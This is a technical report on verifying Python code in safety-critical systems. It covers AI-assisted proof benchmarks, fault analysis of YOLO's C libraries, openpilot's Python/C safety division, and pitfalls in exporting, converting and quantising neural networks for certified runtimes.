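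Lahiri would like such a tool to be right about 99.99% of the time. Here it accepted roughly one buggy program in 20. That error rate is acceptable for finding bugs and deciding what to review, but far too high for arguing that a braking function is safe. Results also depended heavily on the model. Under the same restrictions, GPT-5 mini proved 56 of the correct programs and 38 of the buggy ones.

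### Whether AI will end the shortage

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) predict in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* that AI will dramatically reduce the cost of bug-free software, and that verification could become a routine last step of compiling a program. They use "vericoding" to mean giving a language model a formal specification and having it write both the program and its proof.

The model has no Python program to translate, so it can't mistranslate one, but a team would have to replace its existing code. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on thousands of such tasks in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. *AlgoVeri* (2026) presents a harder set based on classical algorithms. In a simpler kind of task, the model receives a finished Dafny program and only has to add the missing proof steps. *AxDafny* (2026) gives a recent result on such a set, DafnyBench:

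| Source | Task | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, at least one of nine models | Write program and proof | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| *AlgoVeri*, GPT-5.3 Codex | Write classical algorithm and proof | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| *AxDafny*, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Add proof steps to a finished program | 92.7% | – | – |

The best score on DafnyBench was 68% in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 had reached 89% by the time of the vericoding study. Better models than those in the table are now available, so current scores are probably higher.

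Other benchmarks, such as VeriBench, start from Python. In each of VeriBench's 113 tasks, a model receives a Python program and has to write a Lean version, a specification and proofs. *POLCA* (2026) includes a sample task, a function that squares a whole number and raises an exception if the input is −1 or 3.14. Even for this small program, it is unclear whether a straightforward translation is faithful. A Lean function that takes only natural numbers can't receive 3.14, so the translation drops the run-time check that the Python program needs.

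*Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents Model-Bench, in which models translate 400 Python programs into TLA+, a language that describes a program as a series of states. With examples in the prompt, the best model produced a version that passed TLA+'s checker for 66.25% of the programs within three attempts. Chen and colleagues also compared the states of each translation with those of a version that people had checked by hand. At best, the two shared 49.55% of their states on average. A translation can evidently run without following the same steps as the original.

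When Chen and colleagues used fixed rules to rewrite the Python into a form closer to TLA+ before translating it, the best overlap rose to 68.54%, but fewer translations ran. The models were from the DeepSeek-V3 generation or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The selection of programs is more informative. Chen and colleagues removed every program that imported a library other than `typing` or `math`, and had a model rewrite those that used classes, recursion or generators.

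The shortage of tools could persist even once proofs are easy to find, because somebody still has to write a specification and make sure it is right. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) excludes the benchmark's NumPy and HumanEval tasks, among others, from its new tests of Lean verification because their specifications were produced largely by machine translation from Python or documentation.

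Existing tests are one possible source of specifications. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,413 property-based tests from real Python projects. Such a test states a general property, for instance that sorting a list never changes its length, and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. An automated system turned 35% of the tests into Lean specifications. The rest show that much ordinary Python is hard to model in Lean, especially code with side effects.

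Libraries raise the same problem, because their definitions are also specifications that can be wrong. In Lahiri's experiment, the staged system proved only 3 of the 9 correct programs that imported modules or used unusual built-in functions, and two of its five false proofs came from this small group. Bursuc and colleagues included 603 tasks based on NumPy's documentation. At least one model solved 77.9% of them in Dafny, but only 7.6% in Lean, where the tasks used a recent feature that the models had rarely seen. These solutions are new programs that meet a specification derived from the documentation, so they don't show that NumPy's own compiled code meets it.

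Lahiri also tried Nagini on his 206 programs. It proved none of them at first, mostly because they had no type annotations. After a model supplied annotations, nearly all the programs reached the verifier, but Nagini proved only 2%. Lahiri attributes this to the missing preconditions and the lack of help with proofs rather than to Nagini.

Program size is the other limit. *Vero* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write and prove collections of connected modules in Lean, and concludes that the agents' weakness is organising the project, not proving individual facts. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) draws 500 proof tasks from real Lean projects, where a proof may depend on definitions in many files. By comparison, the functions in Lahiri's experiment had a median length of seven lines, and the vericoding tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines.

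AI will probably remove much of the work of writing proofs, which has long been one of the most laborious parts of verification. It could also help people write and maintain analysers such as Mopsa, although none of these studies tested that. Better models may write better specifications and library definitions, but a safety engineer will still need evidence that these match the real software. *Vero* relies on people to review every specification, because its automatic checks can show that a specification can be satisfied but not that it is the right one.

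Most results for Python come from HumanEval, LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, whose exercises are solved with short functions that work on a few numbers or strings. A training pipeline, by contrast, reads thousands of files, passes arrays through compiled libraries and updates shared weights for hours. Lwin works with components from real projects, including the PyTorch routine that VeriPy checked, but describes transfer to unfamiliar upstream code as one of the problems still to solve.

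## Where Python runs in deployed safety-critical systems

The need for proofs about Python depends on what Python does in deployed systems, and published accounts disagree about that. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Python use in the safety domain was "now prevalent". Prat, Torens and colleagues (2024), in *Trade Study of Scripting Languages for Avionics Systems*, found "no major example" of Python in safety-critical software. Most of the 2024 team worked at the German Aerospace Center, and one member worked at Collins Aerospace, which makes cockpit electronics.

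The two groups mean different things by use. Bloomfield and colleagues argued from the popularity of Python in machine-learning libraries, which developers can deploy in vehicles, and did not point to a vehicle whose brakes or steering depended on Python. Prat and colleagues knew of Python programs that test avionics and analyse safety requirements, but they did not count these as safety-critical software. At least three roles are possible:

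| Role of the Python code | Example | Likely result of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Building or testing the system | Training a network | A hidden defect in the finished product |
| Non-critical work on board | Scheduling a satellite's tasks | Lost time or data |
| The safety function itself | Deciding whether a steering command is safe | Injury |

Python is certainly common in the first role. The disagreement matters most for the third role, because safety engineers have to supply the strongest evidence there.

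### Polyspace and the C code of YOLO

Bloomfield and colleagues' experiment with YOLO concerns the kind of compiled code that lies beneath Python. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a neural network that finds objects such as cars and pedestrians in images. They chose it because its source code is public and because two of their partners, Nagoya University and the company Witz, had used it in an early prototype of a golf buggy's speed control.

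They used Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial tool that searches for likely faults and for breaches of MISRA C, a set of rules for writing C in critical systems. They ran it on the program that labels images and on the libraries for training, image handling and matrix arithmetic. They also included NVIDIA's code for graphics processors and some webcam code, since both involve several tasks running at once. Polyspace reported these problems:

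| Finding | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Files left open and memory never released | Crashes, corrupted data or unpredictable behaviour |
| Many calls to `free` with no check that they are valid | Wrong but plausible weights in the network |
| Possible divisions by zero in the training code | A crash, if the system trains while in use |
| Weak handling of files and buffers | An attacker could hijack files or overwrite memory |
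| Breaches of two mandatory MISRA C rules | Memory leaks, or a crash when a configuration file is corrupt |
| Two tasks using one image buffer at once | Missed, misclassified or imaginary objects |

The C function `free` releases a block of memory for reuse. If a program frees the block that holds a network's weights too early, it may store other numbers there, and the network will then calculate with those numbers, possibly without a crash.

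The conflict over the image buffer could be just as hard to notice. If one task changes an image while another is reading it, the network may receive parts of two different frames. Bloomfield and colleagues found this conflict in a webcam demonstration and considered what would happen if a car used the same code. A driver who saw a garbled picture on a display might take over, which is fairly safe. If the classifier received the garbled picture instead, the car could miss a pedestrian.

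They suggested that any system using YOLO should check that YOLO is still running, and respond safely if it isn't. That would deal with the crashes, though not with wrong weights or a garbled image.

These findings are potential faults. Bloomfield and colleagues gave no totals and did not say how many were false alarms. They had not yet traced which ones could change the network's output, but planned to find out by reviewing the code by hand. They did establish that an ordinary industrial tool works on this layer of machine-learning software and finds problems worth fixing.

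A Python verifier such as Nagini would miss any fault inside the library, because it assumes the library meets its contract. Both the Python code and the library beneath it need to be checked, and the tools for checking the library are currently much better.

### Why an aerospace team preferred Lua

Prat and colleagues wanted to let customers of an avionics vendor adapt their cockpit displays without access to the vendor's source code. A customer would write a short script that takes readings from the aircraft's data bus and arranges them on a display. The vendor would certify the main software and the interpreter that runs the script, leaving the customer to certify only the script.

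They considered seven interpreters for five languages. They dropped Perl as hard to read and Ruby because it treats even numbers as objects, which costs speed and brings more certification rules into play. They also dropped MicroPython, a small version of Python for microcontrollers, and eLua, a similar version of Lua, because both are meant to run on their own and not inside a larger program. They compared the remaining three as follows:

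| Criterion | Importance | Lua | Python | JavaScript (Espruino) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords in the language | High | 21 | 33 | 64 |
| Complexity of the interpreter | High | Minimal | High | Medium |
| Portability | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Way of running code | High | Direct | Just-in-time compilation | Direct |
| Memory management | Medium | Mark and sweep | Mark and sweep | Fixed-size blocks |
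| Typing | Medium | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Built-in features | Low | Few | Many | Few |
| Community support | Low | High | High | Medium |

Lua, a small language made for embedding in other programs, did best overall. Its interpreter is a single library in standard C, so a team can read it, change it and move it to another operating system with little work. Python did worse mainly because it is big. Python scored best on typing, although Bloomfield and colleagues' complaint about "weakly typed" languages would suggest the opposite.

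The supply of existing verification tools was not a criterion for choosing a language, and it mattered only indirectly, because a checker is easier to write for a language with fewer keywords. Lua itself would need new tools because it converts values between types automatically. Prat and colleagues propose annotations that record which conversions the programmer intended, and a checker that compares them with the code. Python's size counted against it even though the team was prepared to build its own analyser for the right language.

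### Pauses, worst cases and memory

Some of the study's objections apply to interpreters in general and would remain even if a program's results were proved correct, because an output such as a braking command must also arrive in time.

The best-known problem is garbage collection, in which the interpreter looks for objects that the program can no longer reach and frees their memory. The usual method pauses the program while it searches. Suppose a control loop has to finish every 10 milliseconds and normally needs 6. If a collection takes 5 milliseconds, that iteration of the loop takes 11 and the command is late. The collector typically starts when the program has allocated a certain amount of memory or runs short of it, so the timing of the pause depends on what the program has done since it started, and testing may never produce a pause that makes a command late.

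One remedy is to switch off automatic garbage collection and run the collector in a fixed time slot, stopping it when the slot ends. The slot must be long enough for the collector to free objects as fast as the program creates them, or the program will eventually run out of memory.

Prat and colleagues write that engineers can control collection this way in both Lua and Python. For CPython this is only partly true, because it frees most objects by counting references and uses a separate collector for groups of objects that refer to each other. A program can turn off the collector but not the counting:

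```python
frames = load_recent_frames()
frames = None
```

If nothing else refers to the list, the second line frees it and every object that only the list kept in memory before the program moves on. This takes almost no time with three frames but much longer with a million small objects, even though the line looks the same. Prat and colleagues raise this objection to reference counting elsewhere in the study, but their table lists Python under a different method.

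Just-in-time compilation raises a similar difficulty. The interpreter translates a piece of code into machine instructions the first time it runs and stores the result so that later runs are faster. This helps a website, where average speed matters, but engineers designing a control loop have to plan for the slowest pass, which is the one that includes the translation. The stored code also takes up memory, and if the interpreter discards it to save space, the translation can happen again.

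The objection is sound, but the table wrongly applies it to CPython, which ordinarily translates a program into bytecode and interprets that, as the standard version of Lua does. The study's text attributes just-in-time compilation to MicroPython, which the study had already ruled out. If the table were corrected, Lua would lose one of its four advantages under the criteria of high importance but would still win on the other three.

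Memory is the third concern. In most embedded C, engineers know before the program starts how much memory each variable needs. With an interpreter, the size of an object is often unknown until the object is created, so engineers struggle to show that memory will never run out. Repeatedly creating and freeing objects of different sizes also leaves gaps that are too small to reuse. Espruino, the JavaScript interpreter in the comparison, avoids these gaps by storing everything in linked blocks of equal size.

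Prat and colleagues compared designs without running timing tests, so their study doesn't show how long Python's pauses would be in practice. It does show a limit of the analysers described in earlier sections. Mopsa can prove that a program raises no uncaught exception, but not that it responds within 10 milliseconds.

### Scripts on spacecraft

Space missions have gone further with interpreters than aviation has. According to Prat and colleagues, the James Webb Space Telescope uses JavaScript on board to schedule its operations, and the European satellite Euclid uses MicroPython to schedule control procedures. In both cases, they say, the scripts only put tasks in order, while compiled software runs the instruments and handles the data.

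The claim about Euclid needs a better source, though it may well be right. The study cites a 2012 paper about the mission's science ground segment (the systems on Earth that process its data), but MicroPython did not appear until 2014. The European Space Agency has also supported work to run MicroPython on LEON, a family of spacecraft processors, and to begin qualifying its interpreter. The agency at first planned to use it only for non-critical functions.

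Neither telescope carries people, so a faulty script could ruin an expensive mission without injuring anyone. These examples show that engineers will trust an interpreter with valuable hardware when its job, unlike steering a car, is narrow and can tolerate a delay of a few milliseconds.

There are few signs of demand for Python in aviation. Wind River, which makes the real-time operating system VxWorks, announced support for Python in 2019, though without real-time guarantees. Some years later, an engineer posting as JustADude on Python's discussion forum asked for examples of Python in flight-critical software, in a thread titled *Hello*. The engineer had already contacted several makers of real-time operating systems, including Wind River, and had received either no reply or a discouraging one. Nobody in the thread offered an example. This is one person's experience, but it fits what Prat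 and colleagues found in the literature.

### openpilot's division between Python and C

Cars offer a case in which Python does have a hand in steering. openpilot is a driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai that steers, accelerates and brakes more than 300 models of car while the driver watches the road. It runs on a device behind the windscreen. Since its source code is public, anyone can see which parts are Python:

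| Part | Language | Task |
|---|---|---|
| `camerad` | C++ | Reads the cameras |
| `modeld` | Python | Runs the driving network on the images |
| `dmonitoringd` | Python | Judges whether the driver is paying attention |
| `plannerd` | Python | Plans the car's speed |
| `controlsd` | Python | Turns the plan into steering and acceleration |
| Panda firmware | C | Passes or blocks each message to the car |

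openpilot's control loop runs 100 times a second. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an outside analysis from March 2026, traces the loop through three Python files to the panda, a small separate computer between the device running openpilot and the car. Another Python file, `carcontroller.py` in comma.ai's car communication library *opendbc*, builds the messages for each make of car.

Python code therefore computes where the car should go, but according to *openpilot Documentation*, the code that enforces the safety rules is written in C and runs on the panda. comma.ai's *Safety* page gives two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by braking or pressing the cancel button, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react. At the steering limit, the car should take 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways.

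In very simplified form, a check of this kind might look like this:

```c
bool permit(int steer, int last, bool controls_allowed) {
    if (!controls_allowed) return steer == 0;
    return abs(steer) <= MAX && abs(steer - last) <= STEP;
}
```

The variable `controls_allowed` becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver brakes or cancels. While it is false, the panda accepts only a steering request of zero. While it is true, each request must stay below a maximum and close to the previous one. If a fault in the Python code produces a request for full steering lock, the panda blocks the message.

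With this design, an engineer can show that no excessive steering request reaches the car by treating everything from Python as an unknown number and reasoning about a few lines of C. The proof doesn't depend on the types of the Python variables or on whether the code uses `eval`. Bloomfield and colleagues recommended the same approach for machine learning in general, using a simple monitor to reduce the trust placed in a complex component.

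comma.ai's engineers check the two sides very differently. For the C safety code, the README of *opendbc* from April 2026 lists:

- Cppcheck, a static analyser, with an extension for MISRA C
- strict compiler settings that turn warnings into errors
- unit tests for every supported variant of car, which must run every line of the safety code
- a mutation test, in which engineers plant rule violations to see whether the MISRA check notices

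For the Python library that communicates with cars, the same list has a linter, Ruff, and a type checker, ty. The project still lists full type coverage and full line coverage as goals. An earlier version of the *opendbc* README names Mypy instead of ty. *Welcome to panda*, the README for the panda itself, similarly lists Cppcheck, MISRA rules and tests on real hardware for the firmware, and Ruff and Mypy for its Python library.

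None of these tools is a sound analyser. Cppcheck searches for likely errors in C but isn't guaranteed to find them all, so even the safety code has tests and rules but no proof. Sound tools handle small C programs like comma.ai's well, but comma.ai doesn't list a sound tool among its checks, so evidently verifiers can go unused even when they are available.

The Python processes run on an ordinary Linux system, so pauses are possible. As before, comma.ai's engineers measure them instead of proving a limit. In one version of their test, they run the device and examine a minute of its messages. The average interval between messages must be within 3% of the planned one, and no single gap may exceed 3.5 times the planned interval. Because the test covers only a minute, it can't rule out longer gaps at other times. At 100 messages a second, the limit allows a gap of 35 milliseconds, in which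 a car at motorway speed travels about a metre.

comma.ai has an answer to this. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an undated post about older hardware, it argues that with an attentive driver "doing nothing is always a safe option". If the Python code crashes or stalls, the driver takes over. The panda doesn't need to know what the right command would be, and only has to block dangerous ones. It can't detect a mistake within the limits, such as a gentle drift towards the wrong lane, so the driver has to notice that too.

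Safety then depends on the driver, which brings Python back into the safety argument. The same post's third principle is that the driver must always be paying attention, and it says the code for this is in `driver_monitor.py`. It also claims that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network or anything else that runs on the main device, where that file runs. Both statements can be true only if the driver is responsible for staying alert and the monitoring merely helps. The later *Safety* page partly supports this reading, since its two main requirements don't include driver attention. But it also forbids anyone who publishes a modified version of openpilot from disabling or weakening the monitoring, and it lists this rule with those for changing the C safety code.

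A fault in that Python file could let a driver look at a phone for too long. The panda would still limit the steering as designed, but the 0.9 seconds it allows for a reaction would help little if the driver wasn't watching the road. Some of openpilot's safety, in the ordinary sense of the word, therefore depends on Python code that gets much lighter checks than the firmware.

The arrangement also wouldn't work in a driverless car. Blocking a command doesn't help if the car has to brake for a child and no command arrives. The monitor would have to recognise when braking is necessary, which takes far more than a few comparisons in C. The car's makers could write the larger monitor in C++ or leave more of the safety function in Python.

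### Code that outsiders cannot read

openpilot is easy to study because comma.ai publishes it, which also makes it unusual. Most makers of vehicles, aircraft and medical devices keep their source code secret. If one of them runs a Python script inside a braking system or an infusion pump, it has little reason to say so in public, and a search of the literature like that of Prat and colleagues would not find it. Their "no major example" is good evidence that Python is not an accepted choice for certified avionics, but says less about young companies that came to cars or robots from machine learning.

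How much Python performs safety functions on the road today is unknown, and surveys help only a little. The 2025 survey of autonomous-systems developers counted how many had Python in their deployed code but did not record what that code did. Counting lines of code would not answer the question either, since the most important Python in openpilot may be the small file used to monitor the driver's eyes. Many developers also convert a trained network to run without Python before they install it, so a company's repository can be mostly Python even if its cars run none.

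## Exporting a trained model out of Python

A trained network doesn't need Python to run. It consists of weights and a fixed set of arithmetic operations, which compiled code can perform without an interpreter. Developers can train a network in Python, export it as a graph of operations, and install only the graph and a C or C++ program (the runtime) that executes the graph. Safety engineers would certify the runtime and leave Python unverified.

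The option to export a trained model is probably the best argument against building verifiers for Python. A runtime written in C or C++ can be checked with mature analysers, and once certified it can serve many networks. Interpreter pauses no longer matter because the deployed system has no interpreter. A fault in the training script can still damage the weights, but developers have to test the finished network anyway, since even a correct script can produce a dangerous network.

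The argument assumes that the graph computes the same function as the Python network, which depends on how the developers export it.

### A branch lost in tracing

Many export tools use tracing, which means running the network on an example input and recording the operations on tensors. Reed and Suo, in *Introduction to TorchScript*, show what can go wrong with a function that is essentially this:

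```python
def gate(x):
    if x.sum() > 0: return x
    else: return -x
```

Suppose a developer traces `gate` on the input [2, 1]. The sum is 3, so Python takes the first branch and returns `x` unchanged. The tracer records only the operations that ran, and none of them changed `x`, so the resulting graph returns whatever it receives:

| Input | Result in Python | Result from the graph |
|---|---|---|
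| [2, 1] | [2, 1] | [2, 1] |
| [−2, 1] | [2, −1] | [−2, 1] |

This graph matches the original function on inputs whose sum is positive, so testing only those inputs would miss the difference between them. If the developer had traced the function on [−2, 1] instead, the graph would always return minus `x`.

The tracer that Reed and Suo used, `torch.jit.trace`, prints a warning that the trace "might not generalize to other inputs" but still produces the graph. The tracer is part of TorchScript, an export system that PyTorch (2026) deprecated in January in favour of `torch.export`.

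### How torch.export treats the same branch

`torch.export` also traces, but it normally runs the Python code on fake tensors, which have a shape and a number type but no contents. The sum of a fake tensor has no value, so there is no way to choose a branch. When Wen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *torch.export Tutorial*, tried a function with the same condition, the export stopped with an error. The programmer has to rewrite the branch with a special operation:

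```python
def gate(x):
    return torch.cond(x.sum() > 0,
        lambda x: x.clone(), lambda x: -x, (x,))
```

`torch.export` then traces both branches and puts both in the graph, along with the test that chooses between them. (`clone` makes a copy, so that neither branch returns the input itself.)

Branches that depend on a tensor's shape don't need to be rewritten, because fake tensors have shapes. According to PyTorch's *torch.export Programming Model* (2024), `torch.export` follows the branch that fits the example input and records the condition. Suppose a network treats batches of more than four images differently from smaller ones. An engineer exports it with six images, one from each of a car's cameras, and declares that the graph must accept one to six images. The export fails because the recorded condition, more than four images, doesn't hold for the whole declared range. It would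 succeed with a declared range of five to six. If the engineer declares nothing, `torch.export` fixes the number at six, so the graph can't accept five images and the car needs another way to handle a failed camera.

PyTorch calls `torch.export` sound in comparison with `torch.jit.trace` because it records every condition on sizes that the trace relies on. But ordinary Python values become constants in the graph, so the soundness doesn't extend to them. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a function adds `id(x)`, a number that identifies an object while the program runs, but the exported graph adds 139717771747696 every time.

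Few networks use `id`, but a threshold read from a configuration file would become a constant in the same way, as would the setting that tells a network whether it is in training. If a developer forgets to change that setting before exporting, the graph may keep training-only behaviour, such as randomly setting values to zero. A strict mode of `torch.export` analyses the program's bytecode and gives more guarantees about Python values, but it supports less of the language, and PyTorch recommends the ordinary mode.

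The exported graph usually goes through another converter before it reaches a device. ONNX is a common file format for networks, and PyTorch recommends an ONNX exporter that starts from the `torch.export` graph. NVIDIA's TensorRT can read an ONNX file and build an "engine", a version of the network compiled for one kind of graphics processor. ExecuTorch is PyTorch's runtime for phones and embedded devices. Each conversion can change the network's results. For example, TensorRT may merge operations or use less precise numbers to make the network faster.

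### Why the graph is easier to analyse than its source

Wen and colleagues export a small network whose Python code adds two inputs, applies a layer of weights and replaces negative results with zero. In simplified form, the graph is:

```text
add    = add(x, y)                     # 8 × 100
linear = linear(add, weights, bias)    # 8 × 10
relu   = relu(linear)                  # 8 × 10
```

The plus sign in the Python code could have called any addition method in the program, but in the graph it is one specific operation on two arrays of 32-bit numbers with known shapes. The graph has no imports, exception handlers or attributes that appear at run time. It also has no branches or loops, apart from explicit operations such as `torch.cond`, so an analyser can visit each operation once and doesn't need widening.

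The number of operations is also manageable. An analyser needs a rule for each ONNX operator, and there were 154 when Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues studied the format. The interval rule for `relu`, for example, turns a range of −3 to 5 into 0 to 5.

Much of the exported model's simplicity comes from choices fixed during the export, and the analyser can't check whether they were right. If tracing removed half of `gate`, a proof about the remaining half would be valid for that half but not for the original function. Someone also still has to check the compiled code that implements each operator.

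### How often converters fail

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 resolved problem reports, half about the ONNX converter for PyTorch and half about the one for TensorFlow. The converter crashed in 56% of them and produced a model that was valid but behaved wrongly in 33%. About three quarters of the failures arose in the step where the converter replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent.

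The 33% is a share of reported failures and doesn't show how often conversion changes a model. To estimate that, Jajal and colleagues converted 1,761 real models from the website Hugging Face with each converter, along with thousands of random networks built to exercise unusual combinations of operations. They counted a model as different if any output changed by 10⁻⁷ or more:

| Models and converter | Models tried | Converted and ran | Outputs differed |
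|---|---|---|---|
| Real, TensorFlow | 1,761 | 1,221 | 9 (0.7%) |
| Real, PyTorch | 1,761 | 1,372 | 11 (0.8%) |
| Random, TensorFlow | 1,820 | 263 | 220 (84%) |
| Random, PyTorch | 1,724 | 981 | 100 (10%) |

Jajal and colleagues report that 9% of the random networks they generated gave different outputs, but they count networks that never ran in the total. Among those that ran, the share was about a quarter.

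Some of these differences may be harmless. Near 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so a limit this strict can catch ordinary rounding. Converters often reorder operations to make a network faster, which can change how results are rounded. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the first sum is rounded back to 100,000,000, but subtracting first gives 1.

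Short sequences of operations explained the failures better than individual operations did, since the failing and correct networks used nearly all the same operations. Of the 320 random networks with different outputs, 312 contained a sequence that also appeared in another failing network but in none of the correct ones. The converters' tests contained very few of the sequences that the failing networks shared. A team that exports a standard network can therefore expect fewer failures than one that exports an architecture it invented.

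Jajal and colleagues collected the reports in January 2023, before PyTorch's exporter was rebuilt around `torch.export`, so the percentages may not describe current converters. A more recent study of well-known networks, *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026), compared the decisions of four image classifiers and a text classifier before and after conversion, using 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision reproduced every decision.

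### Same accuracy, different decisions

Developers often also quantise a network, storing its numbers less precisely, typically as 8-bit integers. This makes the network smaller and faster, which matters in a car. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so the converter has to choose a scale for each group of numbers, often by running the network on a few hundred sample inputs.

In some of Rane's tests, quantisation ruined the network, and any accuracy check would have caught that. In four others, accuracy stayed within one percentage point, but many individual decisions changed:

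| Network and runtime | Change in accuracy | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50, ONNX Runtime | −0.15 points | 4.07% |
| ResNet 50, ExecuTorch | −0.48 points | 2.48% |
| ResNet 50, LiteRT | −0.42 points | 2.42% |
| DeiT tiny, LiteRT | −0.06 points | 3.65% |

In the first row, quantisation corrected 102 mistakes and introduced 114, so the total rose by only 12. About a hundred other decisions changed from one wrong answer to another. Two versions of that network built with different sample inputs disagreed on 3.44% of the images.

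When accuracy held up, the changed decisions were mostly ones where the original network gave its top two answers similar probabilities. For one image, it gave golden retriever 0.14 and cocker spaniel 0.12, and quantisation reversed the order. Rane therefore proposes that developers test the converted model on the 200 training inputs where the original network's top two answers are closest, and investigate if any decision changes. For the image classifiers, this test caught all 40 conversions that had changed at least 0.5% of decisions and raised no false alarms on the exact conversions. Testing on 200 random images caught 38 of the 40.

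### What equivalence tests leave out

Rane's test is a form of equivalence testing, in which developers give the original and exported networks the same inputs and compare the results. It is the main defence against a faulty conversion, and it can reveal gross failures such as the all-zero outputs, "not a number" values and wrongly ordered tensors listed in *AIPC* (2026). Developers have to remember to do it, though, because PyTorch leaves the ONNX exporter's `verify` option off by default.

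Developers also have to choose a tolerance for differences between the original network's outputs and the exported one's. Jajal and colleagues found no established way to choose it, and mention one tool that uses 10⁻⁷ and another that uses 10⁻³. Suppose a car brakes when the network's confidence exceeds 0.5. If the original network gives 0.5004 and the exported one gives 0.4996, the difference is within 10⁻³, but the car would brake only with the original. A stricter tolerance makes such cases rarer but doesn't rule them out, and it gives the developer more reports of harmless rounding.

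A small difference can also grow when a network controls a machine, because each action changes what the camera sees next. *When Faster VLA Deployment Changes Closed-Loop Behavior* (2026) reports tests of a robot-control network in PyTorch and after export to ONNX, with 300 attempts on each set of tasks. On one set, the success rates were 73.3% and 74.0%. On the other, success fell from 56.7% to 33.0%. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, so the conversion may not account for the whole drop. In an earlier version of the setup, the outputs at each step were very similar to PyTorch's (a cosine similarity of about 0.98, where 1 means the same direction), yet the robot never completed a task.

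Most importantly, equivalence tests cover only the tested inputs. Rane's 200 images are well chosen for finding quantisation errors, but they would miss the lost branch in `gate` if none reached it.

### Runtimes certified for cars

Certified runtimes exist. NVIDIA sells DriveOS, an operating system for computers in vehicles. *Safe Travels*, an NVIDIA blog post by Burke, reported that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had found version 5.2 to meet ASIL B. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 has four such levels, from A to D (the strictest). The certified version included TensorRT, according to NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future*. NVIDIA (2025) says TÜV SÜD has since certified DriveOS 6.0 to ASIL D.

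Only part of the product is certified. In DriveOS 6.0, NVIDIA supplied TensorRT's safety runtime only for the safety version of QNX, a commercial operating system. Developers could use a "proxy" runtime on other systems, but NVIDIA states that the proxy isn't certified.

Certificates also apply to particular versions. In its July release notes for TensorRT 11.0.1 on DriveOS 7.2.5, NVIDIA (2026) describes support for safety QNX as limited and warns of possible errors and degraded accuracy. Some networks that use sine or cosine may fail to load on safety QNX. The suggested workaround is to use the proxy, which lets developers keep working but doesn't give them a certified system to put in a car.

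NVIDIA plans to add a reference checker that will run each compiled routine in an engine on the target hardware, using boundary test cases, and compare the results with a separate calculation on an ordinary processor. If the difference exceeds a tolerance, the tool will report which layer is affected. This could catch a faulty routine that has little effect on the network's usual answers. The checker will test the engine's routines but not prove them correct, and it won't check whether the graph matches the original Python.

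### Compilers with proofs

A verified compiler would give a stronger guarantee. CompCert, the best-known example, compiles C and has a computer-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code requires. The proof covers every program the compiler accepts, on every input, so engineers don't need a new proof for each program.

AWS is building a compiler of this kind, called Waimea, for Trainium, its machine learning chip. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), an AWS scientist and chief architect of the Lean proof assistant, says the project has about 200,000 lines of Lean code. The long-term goal is to prove that compiling a program into Trainium machine code preserves its meaning.

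The team has a simulator of the chip, written in Lean, which hardware and verification engineers share. The AI model Claude has also translated Flocq, a library of proofs about floating-point arithmetic, from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean. Both are groundwork for the proof, but De Moura does not report that anyone has finished it. The chip's specification changes several times a week and each generation has several hundred instructions, so De Moura considers AI essential for keeping up.

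AWS wants Waimea to prevent compiler errors from spoiling training runs that cost millions of dollars, which is also a different goal from vehicle safety. A similar compiler for a car's processor would remove much of the need to test each conversion, but its proof would start from the program the compiler is given. If that program is a graph exported from Python, the proof wouldn't cover mistakes in the export.

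### What stays in Python

Even a perfect export and runtime would leave some Python code that matters, and preprocessing is the easiest to overlook. During training, a Python script might divide each pixel value by 255 so that the network receives numbers between 0 and 1. The car's software has to do the same, often in C++ code written by someone else. If that code omits the division, a pixel value of 128 reaches the network as 128 instead of about 0.5.

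An equivalence test that starts from the network's input won't find this, because the original and exported networks give the same bad answer to the same bad image. Rane computed the preprocessing once and gave every runtime identical numbers, so the 34 exact conversions provide no evidence about this kind of fault. Developers can reduce the risk by moving the division into the network before export. They can also run the whole chain on recorded camera images and compare its output with the Python version's.

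An exported model also keeps the effects of faulty training code, such as a broadcasting mistake in the loss. Testing may not reveal these effects if data leakage has made the results too optimistic. Bloomfield and colleagues saw a strong role for formal methods in establishing where training data came from and how developers processed it, but exporting a model doesn't help establish either.

Control logic may also stay in Python after the model is exported. In comma.ai's openpilot, for example, Python code turns the exported network's output into a steering command.

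### Whether to rewrite the rest

For the network itself, export now automates most of the rewriting that Bloomfield and colleagues advised organisations to consider. Their advice is still good for control logic if the code is short and changes slowly. A team could rewrite a few hundred lines of braking logic in C or Ada, run a sound analyser on the result, and compare its commands with the Python version's on recorded drives.

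Rewriting the code in C or C++ may introduce new faults, including memory errors that Python would have prevented. Bloomfield and colleagues cautioned that organisations should understand the problems of both languages. A team that moves to C without a sound analyser may end up with code that is less safe than the Python it replaced.

Bloomfield and colleagues limited this advice to deployed software, and it makes much less sense for data preparation and training. Training scripts change often and depend on large Python libraries, much of which a team would have to replace or connect to the new language. An analyser for that language still wouldn't detect wrong labels. Better Python tools and careful data checks are more practical for this code than a rewrite.

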